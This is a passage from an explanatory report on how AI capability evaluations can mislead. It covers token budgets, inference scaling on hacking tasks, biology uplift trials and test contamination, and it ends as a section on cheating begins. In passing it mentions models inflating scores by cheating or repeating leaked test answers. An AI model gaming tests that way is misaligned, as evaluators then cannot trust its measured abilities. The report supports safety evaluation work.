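| How the testers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether the reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| The date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% |

Abstracts are even less informative. Only 2.2% of those about models with a reasoning mode state whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts, by the audit's estimate, draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

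Many papers also test models that are well behind the best available. On an index of general ability, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading model at the time of the test. That is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 10.45-point figure depends on the auditors' assumption that testing took place 180 days before publication unless a paper gave a date. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

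An AI model extracted most of the data. The auditors did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a better setup. The papers are mostly about professional tasks and were not written to decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards. But a policymaker who cites one as evidence that AI cannot do something usually cannot find out how hard the testers tried. Reporting is improving slowly. The share of full texts that state every relevant setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

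## How much capability does a small computing budget hide?

An AI agent may still be making progress on a task when it reaches its token budget. The testers then stop the run and record a failure, although nobody knows how it would have ended. Statisticians call this censoring. It also occurs in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive, because the researchers know only that those patients survived at least until then.

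In the earlier example with 40 successes in 200 runs, suppose that 100 runs ended with a wrong answer and the other 60 ran out of tokens. With more tokens, the success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if none of those 60 runs would have succeeded, to 50%, if all of them would have. The confidence interval, which reached only 24.7%, doesn't include this uncertainty. A similar share of runs would run out of tokens if the test were repeated with the same budget, so the error is a bias.

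Many of the 60 were probably hopeless, because agents that are stuck tend to keep going. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which tested 27 models on 191 tasks, found that a typical model's failed runs took about twice as many rounds of text generation as its successful ones. So 50% is an extreme upper bound.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long a task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve it. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking puzzles. The relationship is roughly a power law:

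tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. There is a lot of variation around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking.

AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the exponent implies. Even if *a* is 1, a 40-hour task would need only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which means millions or tens of millions rather than billions. Both sets of numbers come from work that AISI described as forthcoming, so they are best treated as approximate.

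A fixed budget therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks but not at short ones. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Cutting off these attempts is a serious problem for capability thresholds, because they often concern whole attacks rather than short exercises.

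### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can spend a large budget on one long attempt or divide it among several shorter ones. If each short attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a puzzle takes few tokens but requires a lucky idea, so each attempt has a 20% chance of success. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds about 89% of the time, while one long attempt might stick with a bad idea. But if a task needs about 4 million tokens of steady work, an attempt limited to 1 million tokens will almost certainly fail, and ten such attempts are little better than one. A single attempt with 10 million tokens might well succeed.

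Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that many agent tasks are of the second kind. On a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little between successes. The success rate on each task therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying low at small budgets and then rising over a fairly narrow range. This rise happens at different budgets for different tasks, so the average over a whole test climbs smoothly.

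A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long attempts testers use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on programming contests and found that after the first few compactions, using extra tokens to continue an attempt improved results no faster than using them on independent attempts. Expert human contestants kept improving faster than that. Better ways of remembering earlier work might therefore raise an agent's score at large budgets.

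### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, extra tokens usually made little difference to the results of cyber tests. Models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each used unusually large budgets to run some of their private tests on older and newer models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

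Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models gained more than older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points. If the threshold were 30%, the model would score well below it at the smaller budget and reach it at the larger one. Gains of this size cannot continue indefinitely, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

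AISI and Irregular ran enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to measure the rates precisely. They also could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolding's.

A single attempt with a large budget costs little. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. A student could afford several attempts. Evaluators pay more because they need to run many tasks several times, but five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in a later AISI test, would cost only about $3,550 at $10 per attempt.

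A low success rate may not deter an attacker either. Irregular measures cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, provided the attacker can tell which attempt worked. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and later rises as runs that won't succeed use up tokens. Token price is a poor guide to cost per success. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tested agents that control robots, found that cost per success ranged from $11.20 to $93.30 among three models, and was not lowest for the model with the cheapest tokens.

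Many tests still let AI agents spend much less than a human would cost for the same task. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars of labour, but the agents spend at most a few dollars per run. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because a task is larger from spending more relative to what a human would cost. Spending $10 on a task that would take an expert a whole day is spending more because the task is larger, and an attacker would have little reason to avoid it.

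### The same method on seven tests

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from AISI, tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking by trying larger budgets on seven sets of tasks. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 on five of the sets, and each model attempted each task ten times. For the other two sets, both made up of hacking tasks, they reused earlier AISI results, which covered ten models on one set and five on the other.

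All the models used the same deliberately simple scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main tests and up to 100 million on the hacking tasks. Compaction let long runs continue. On the main tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if another AI model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

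The table gives averages across the six models. The last two columns compare one run with ten shorter runs that use the same total number of tokens.

| Test | Largest usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget (points) | Success, one run | Success, best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
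| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Models did considerably better on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam when given more than the usual computing budget. The spread in gains between models was almost as large as the average gain, and the FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems.

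The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the comparison starts from the largest budgets in use. AISI reports that performance on those tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Readers often cannot find out which budget produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues found no stated token limit in 42 of the 61 sources they checked that report or describe results on the five main tests.

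On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not. Someone with a real research question has no answer key, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use. But a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so feedback is realistic in cyber tests.

The ten-run success rates also use a somewhat lenient standard, since they count a task as solved if any run solved it. For HealthBench, success in the last two columns means scoring above the median of all the answers in the study. A patient who received ten answers could not check which one the doctors' marking scheme rated best.

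On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared the models task by task and found that newer ones solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently, but did not always use fewer tokens. A small budget may therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. The newer models gained less from dividing the budget among ten runs, and at the full budget a few of them scored slightly lower on FrontierMath when it was divided.

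### Effects on time horizons

A small budget also shortens a model's measured time horizon. Evaluators calculate the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses a chosen rate, such as 50% or 80%. If the budget cuts off attempts at the longest tasks, the curve crosses that rate at too short a length.

AISI estimated how long a hacking task models can complete at an 80% success rate with different token budgets. When the budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the task length rose about sevenfold for the best models, from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

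The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. A government that relied on the small-budget trend would expect models to reach a threshold later than they actually do.

But the 14-hour figure is very uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the estimate extends beyond the data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and for most of the set AISI used experts' guesses of how long each task takes instead of measured times. AISI also said in that earlier report that horizons are impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the best models then succeed at nearly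 every task. It kept the limit to compare models over time, but warned that this understates what they can do.

In the same report, however, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. Some newer models can evidently do a day's work with fewer tokens than the power law suggests, and AISI accepts that the relationship may shift as models improve.

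Software tests have also run short of difficult tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### When more tokens stop helping

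Testers might conclude that they have found a model's limit if its score stops rising well before the budget runs out. METR (2026), in a note on how to measure ability, treats a single score as adequate when the curve levels off early, but not when it keeps rising as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, at the end of the budget, it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is less than about 0.3 points for the last doubling.

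By this standard, every model levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. One plausible reason is that a model cannot check its answer in a medical conversation, whereas it can test code by running it. AISI expects extra computing to help most where models can check their answers. The models may still have had more medical ability than the flat curve showed. Letting them submit more than one answer raised the share of runs with an above-median answer by 14 percentage points, and most of that gain came within three submissions.

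A flat curve may also come from the rule for ending a run. Over 90% of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A higher token limit could not have helped those runs much, though a different prompt or a fresh start might have. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up the whole budget, so a larger budget might well have raised the score.

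*Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows how the test method can create a plateau in measured performance. It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fifteen hard programming tasks. When the model generated separate solutions and the testers kept the best, it solved 80% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, so extra tokens appeared not to help. When it could instead run its code, see the result and revise, its success rate rose from 58% to 93% over the same range and approached 100% at 20,000 tokens. Testers who had tried only the first method would have wrongly concluded that the model could solve only about 80% of the tasks.

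When an agent can test and revise its work but extra tokens still don't help, the evidence of a real limit is better. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents that train other models. On the hardest maths test, about 14 million additional tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agents had settled on a strategy early and spent the extra tokens refining it. Using more tokens this way would probably have achieved little, but a person might still have improved the result by suggesting a better strategy.

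Scores sometimes stop rising with a larger budget for reasons that have more to do with the tasks than with the model. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a sufficient budget as the smallest one at which a model keeps at least 95% of the accuracy it has with no limit. On two sets of routine maths problems, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough, but on harder competition problems no budget met this definition. On The Last Ones, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

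A curve that is still rising at the token limit can also mislead, because a larger budget may not raise the score much. Testers usually draw the curve from a single set of runs, counting each run as a failure until it succeeds. METR did this for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold and was worried to find that the score had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens. It then reran the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Perhaps an agent near its limit hurries to submit whatever it has, which produces a burst of successes that it might otherwise have reached a little later. METR therefore distinguishes the curve within one set of runs from the results of separate runs at each budget. Ideally, the agent would know its budget from the start, because it may plan differently for a small budget than for a large one.

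METR's result is the best evidence against assuming that every low score is due to a small budget. It concerns one model on software tasks, and AISI cites it as a reason to doubt that AISI's own results extend to all software engineering. *OpenRUA*, whose tests included a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found diminishing returns within the budgets it tried.

A budget that was enough for one model may be too small for its successor. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off at smaller budgets, while later models generally continued to improve. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that models from every period it examined eventually plateaued, but the largest useful budget grew over time. Unlike AISI, it found no consistent change in how much models gain from each additional token. AISI mentions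 an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not.

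## Do trials with human participants understate how much AI helps misuse?

Thresholds for biological weapons usually concern what people could do with a model's help, and a model's own test scores don't measure that directly. Some evaluators therefore run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. The evaluators randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus one or more AI models, then compare the two groups' results.

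Suppose 10% of the internet group and 20% of the AI group complete a task. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of success rates is 2. Some papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here they are 0.11 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 2.25. When success is rare, the two ratios are nearly the same.

### Poor use, short trials and small groups

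An uplift trial measures the model and the participants together. If the participants ask vague questions, miss the model's mistakes or ignore its good advice, the trial will show less uplift than better users would get, and another trial with similar people will have the same shortfall. This is under-elicitation by the participants. It matters less if the threshold is about novices, because real novices would also use the model clumsily. But a novice who has spent months on a plan may have learned to use the model much better than someone who joined a trial last week.

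A short time limit lowers the success rate in both groups, but it doesn't necessarily lower the ratio between them. In a hypothetical trial, each person has a 1% chance per week of completing a project in the internet group and a 2% chance in the AI group.

| Length of trial | Internet group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 7.7% | 14.9% | 7.2 points | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 40.7% | 65.0% | 24.3 points | 1.6 |
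| 5 years | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 points | 1.1 |

The ratio is highest in the shortest trial, because the internet group later catches up. But the eight-week trial does understate how many extra successes would come from a year of access.

A short time limit lowers the ratio if the benefits of AI take time to appear. Suppose the AI group needs four weeks to learn to use the model, and does no better than the internet group until then. After eight weeks the ratio is about 1.5 instead of 1.9. If the project takes everyone at least ten weeks, nobody in either group succeeds in an eight-week trial, so the ratio is undefined.

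Having too few participants, by contrast, increases random error, which can make the result too high as easily as too low. Readers go wrong when they treat "no statistically significant difference" as "no difference". In the earlier example with 200 runs, a model passed only if the upper confidence limit was below the threshold, so a smaller test was harder to pass. But a developer who passes a model whenever a trial finds no significant uplift has an incentive to run a small trial, because it is less likely to detect a real effect. Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect of a given size its power.

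### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory biology. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It assigned 76 to the internet group and 77 to the AI group, which could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

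Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Using only harmless materials, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how to do it. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

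| Task | Internet group | AI group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
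| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. The interval is so wide that AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

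Nearly everyone had expected more successes. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, for predictions before the trial. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

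Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 12.3% (an odds ratio of 2). Raising that chance to 90% would require about 440 people in each group, by a standard approximation.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets further in a task counts at every step along the way.

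The trial suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. A forum post about the trial is titled *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

The effect of the eight-week limit is harder to judge. On the cell-growing task, the median time to success was about 31 days in the AI group and 45 days in the internet group, so the internet group may have been catching up, as in the invented trial. On the harder tasks, most people had not succeeded when the trial ended. More time would probably have raised completion in both groups, but nobody knows how it would have affected the ratio.

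### Did the participants use the models badly?

Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using AI models before it began. The AI group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some people hardly used the models. About 40% never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. The true share may be lower, because the count leaves out images sent to Anthropic's Claude.

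In a post for METR, one of the trial's researchers suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI effectively. The researcher adds that outside developers can take months to build useful tools around a new model. A trial that starts soon after a model's release would miss any benefit from those tools.

However, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more did better. On the cell-growing task, a one standard deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. For image uploads, the odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52.

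These results count against the idea that the participants just needed to use AI more. They don't show whether the participants used it well, since someone can send hundreds of poor prompts. People who are struggling may also ask for more help, which would hide a real benefit. Too few people completed the harder tasks for Hong and colleagues to repeat the analysis on those tasks.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that trial participants use AI poorly. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the trial jointly with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours per task.

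AI access raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times as accurate, but the ratio of 17% to 5% is about 3.4. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert results.

Yet the models often did better without the novices. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices who had AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. So a novice who had copied the best model's answers would have done far better than the average participant. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

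Some of this shortfall would be hard for a novice to avoid, because a novice doesn't know beforehand which model will be best. There were also exceptions:

- On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3%, about the same as the models' average of 41.1%.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found the questions posted online, so the novices' score may be too high.
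- On a long virology task, novices with AI beat the models' average, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as zero.

The virology task was also the only one of the eight tests on which the AI group did not beat the internet group, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to contribute.

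On most of the tests in this trial, the AI group's scores rose as the hours passed, while the internet group's scores barely changed. A shorter time limit would therefore have lowered the ratio. Scale AI's *LLM novice uplift* reports that the largest gaps between the groups were on the longer, more complex tasks.

The two trials do not contradict each other. Participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial only had to submit a correct answer, which a model can often supply by itself. Active Site's participants had to turn the answer into a working experiment.

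### Wrong advice from the models

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offered another explanation for Active Site's result. The paper, a joint project of SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

It looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants have to plan at a computer, choosing the right materials and a suitable method, before doing any laboratory work. The original records showed that 56 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials, but only 12 had completed the task. Practical skill therefore seemed to be the main obstacle.

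But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and according to their notebooks, many then used the wrong ones. By the final attempt, only 29 people had both the right materials and a method that could work. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56.

The 41% figure may make the practical work look easier than it was, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show how much AI helped compared with the internet. Still, more people in the AI group failed at planning, where a text-based model should be most useful, than at the practical work that followed.

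If the models would have given the same wrong advice to anyone, the participants were not to blame, and the trial was a fair measure of what mid-2025 models could do for a novice. The reanalysis only partly supports this explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so a more skilled user might have got correct advice from the same models. Poor prompts and weak models probably both contributed to the wrong advice.

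The reanalysis gives a stronger reason not to apply the 2025 result to newer models. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and future trials could find more uplift. If newer models also need less careful prompting, novices will lose less of the benefit to poor prompting.

Trials will usually lag behind model releases. METR's post notes that four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy. The post recommends running trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each new model.

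### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Few developers have used uplift trials to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

Anthropic ran that trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, to help decide whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. ASL-3 is a stronger set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

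| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with them. It called this step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

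The caution was reasonable, if only because of random error. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. For Sonnet 4, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, so random error alone is unlikely to explain its pass.

Neither interval accounts for the possibility that participants used the model poorly or had too little time. Anthropic gave them no guidance on which tools to use or how to use them, and two days is a short time to learn. If better use of the model had raised the Opus 4 group's average from 63% to 70%, the ratio would have reached 2.8.

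The upper level of 5 was impossible to reach, because the internet group averaged 25% and even a perfect score in the AI group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. A trial has less room to show uplift when the internet group does well.

A 2024 pilot study had a similar problem. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but the procedures were easy enough that both groups did surprisingly well, which left little for Claude to improve.

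### Ways a trial can overstate uplift

Active Site's participants had a working laboratory and did not have to find suppliers, buy equipment or avoid attracting attention. Hong and colleagues also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. In a real project, both groups would succeed less often.

Leaving steps out of a trial, like limiting its time, need not change the ratio between the two groups' completion rates. Suppose a real project has one more step than the trial, and only a tenth of people in each group can manage it. Completion falls tenfold in both groups and the ratio stays the same, but AI now adds a tenth as many successes per hundred people. If AI also helps with the missing step, a trial that leaves it out will understate the ratio. Active Site's trial therefore probably overstates how many novices could finish a real project, but the missing steps could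 make its ratio either too high or too low.

The internet group's inability to ask people for help is a more direct reason to expect an overestimate. Active Site's participants could read online forums but could not post questions, send emails or ask anyone else for help. The same rules applied to the AI group, but its members could ask a model instead. A real novice without AI might have an experienced friend or pay someone for advice, in which case AI would add less than it did in the trial.

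Participants also know whether they have AI, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may affect their results. People with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed.

Active Site and Anthropic both switched off or removed safeguards, so their participants may have received more help than an ordinary customer would. Doing so is the right choice when testing for a capability threshold, and the safeguards of 2025 may not have made much difference. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards.

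A written plan is also much easier to produce than a weapon. Every participant in Anthropic's acquisition trial made at least one critical error. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect stand-ins for real situations, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. Other tests share this weakness, since models can do very well on written questions without being equally useful in a laboratory.

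METR concludes in its post that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the real effect of AI in biology, and that seems right for uplift trials in general. The evidence for an underestimate is better in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues measured how much performance the participants left unused, and nobody has made a comparable measurement of the effects that lead trials to overestimate.

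### Are novices the right people to test?

The participants in all of these trials were novices or people without specialist training. The results may be accurate for novices but still be weak evidence about people with more skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers, while novices may not know enough to do either. Better judgement would have helped a lot in the DNA task, where many participants went ahead with the wrong materials.

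To see why the choice of participants matters, suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a trained biologist's from 20% to 30%. AI doubles the novice's chance and multiplies the biologist's by 1.5. But it adds one success for every thousand novices who try, and a hundred for every thousand biologists. Which group is the greater worry then depends on how many people in each would try, and there are far more novices than trained biologists.

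A developer cannot use a novice trial to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold for experts. For example, a model could be below Anthropic's threshold for people with a basic technical background but above its threshold for expert teams that might make novel weapons. METR's post says expert trials will be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and dangerous research needs closer oversight.

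Experts also differ widely in ability, so it is hard to establish how well they do without AI. In the comments on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one reader replies that random assignment should solve this with enough experts, perhaps 100. Random assignment would make the two groups similar on average, but 100 people may be too few. With 50 in each group, a trial would have only about 30% power to detect a rise in success from 20% to 30%. Evaluators could get more information from the same number of people by grading the quality of the work, as Anthropic did, instead of recording only success or failure.

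## Which errors make models look more capable, and do they cancel the gap?

Tests that a model takes alone can err in both directions, as uplift trials can. Several common errors raise a model's score above the success rate it could honestly reach. If a model scores 20% partly by cheating, its honest score is lower, so a below-threshold verdict is more likely to be right. In principle, these errors could offset weak elicitation, which lowers scores.

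### Test answers in the training data

The training text of language models often includes published tests and their answers, so a model can score well by repeating an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured contamination in four downloadable models on 20 public tests. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming test HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in the original.

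The researchers then recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last among the four models. The others lost 5.0, 1.5 and 1.3 points. ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, so 16.6 points may be too large a correction. But it may also have been trained on questions that it didn't reproduce word for word, which would make the correction too small.

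Small changes to familiar tasks also lower scores. On 89 programming tasks, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8% of the time on the original versions and 68.0% on versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The new versions may be a little harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

Evaluators can keep a test private, as AISI and Irregular did with their hacking tasks. But *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that this closes only one of five routes to contamination. A model may still have read the documents that the questions came from, learned how a predicted event turned out, or practised many questions with the same pattern. It may also find the answer during the test.

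Prior knowledge isn't always an error, though. Angulo and colleagues count it as contamination only if it lets a model score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. If a threshold is about helping novices make known weapons, a model that remembers a published method can help them. But remembering an old software flaw should not count towards a threshold about finding new ones.

### Cheating

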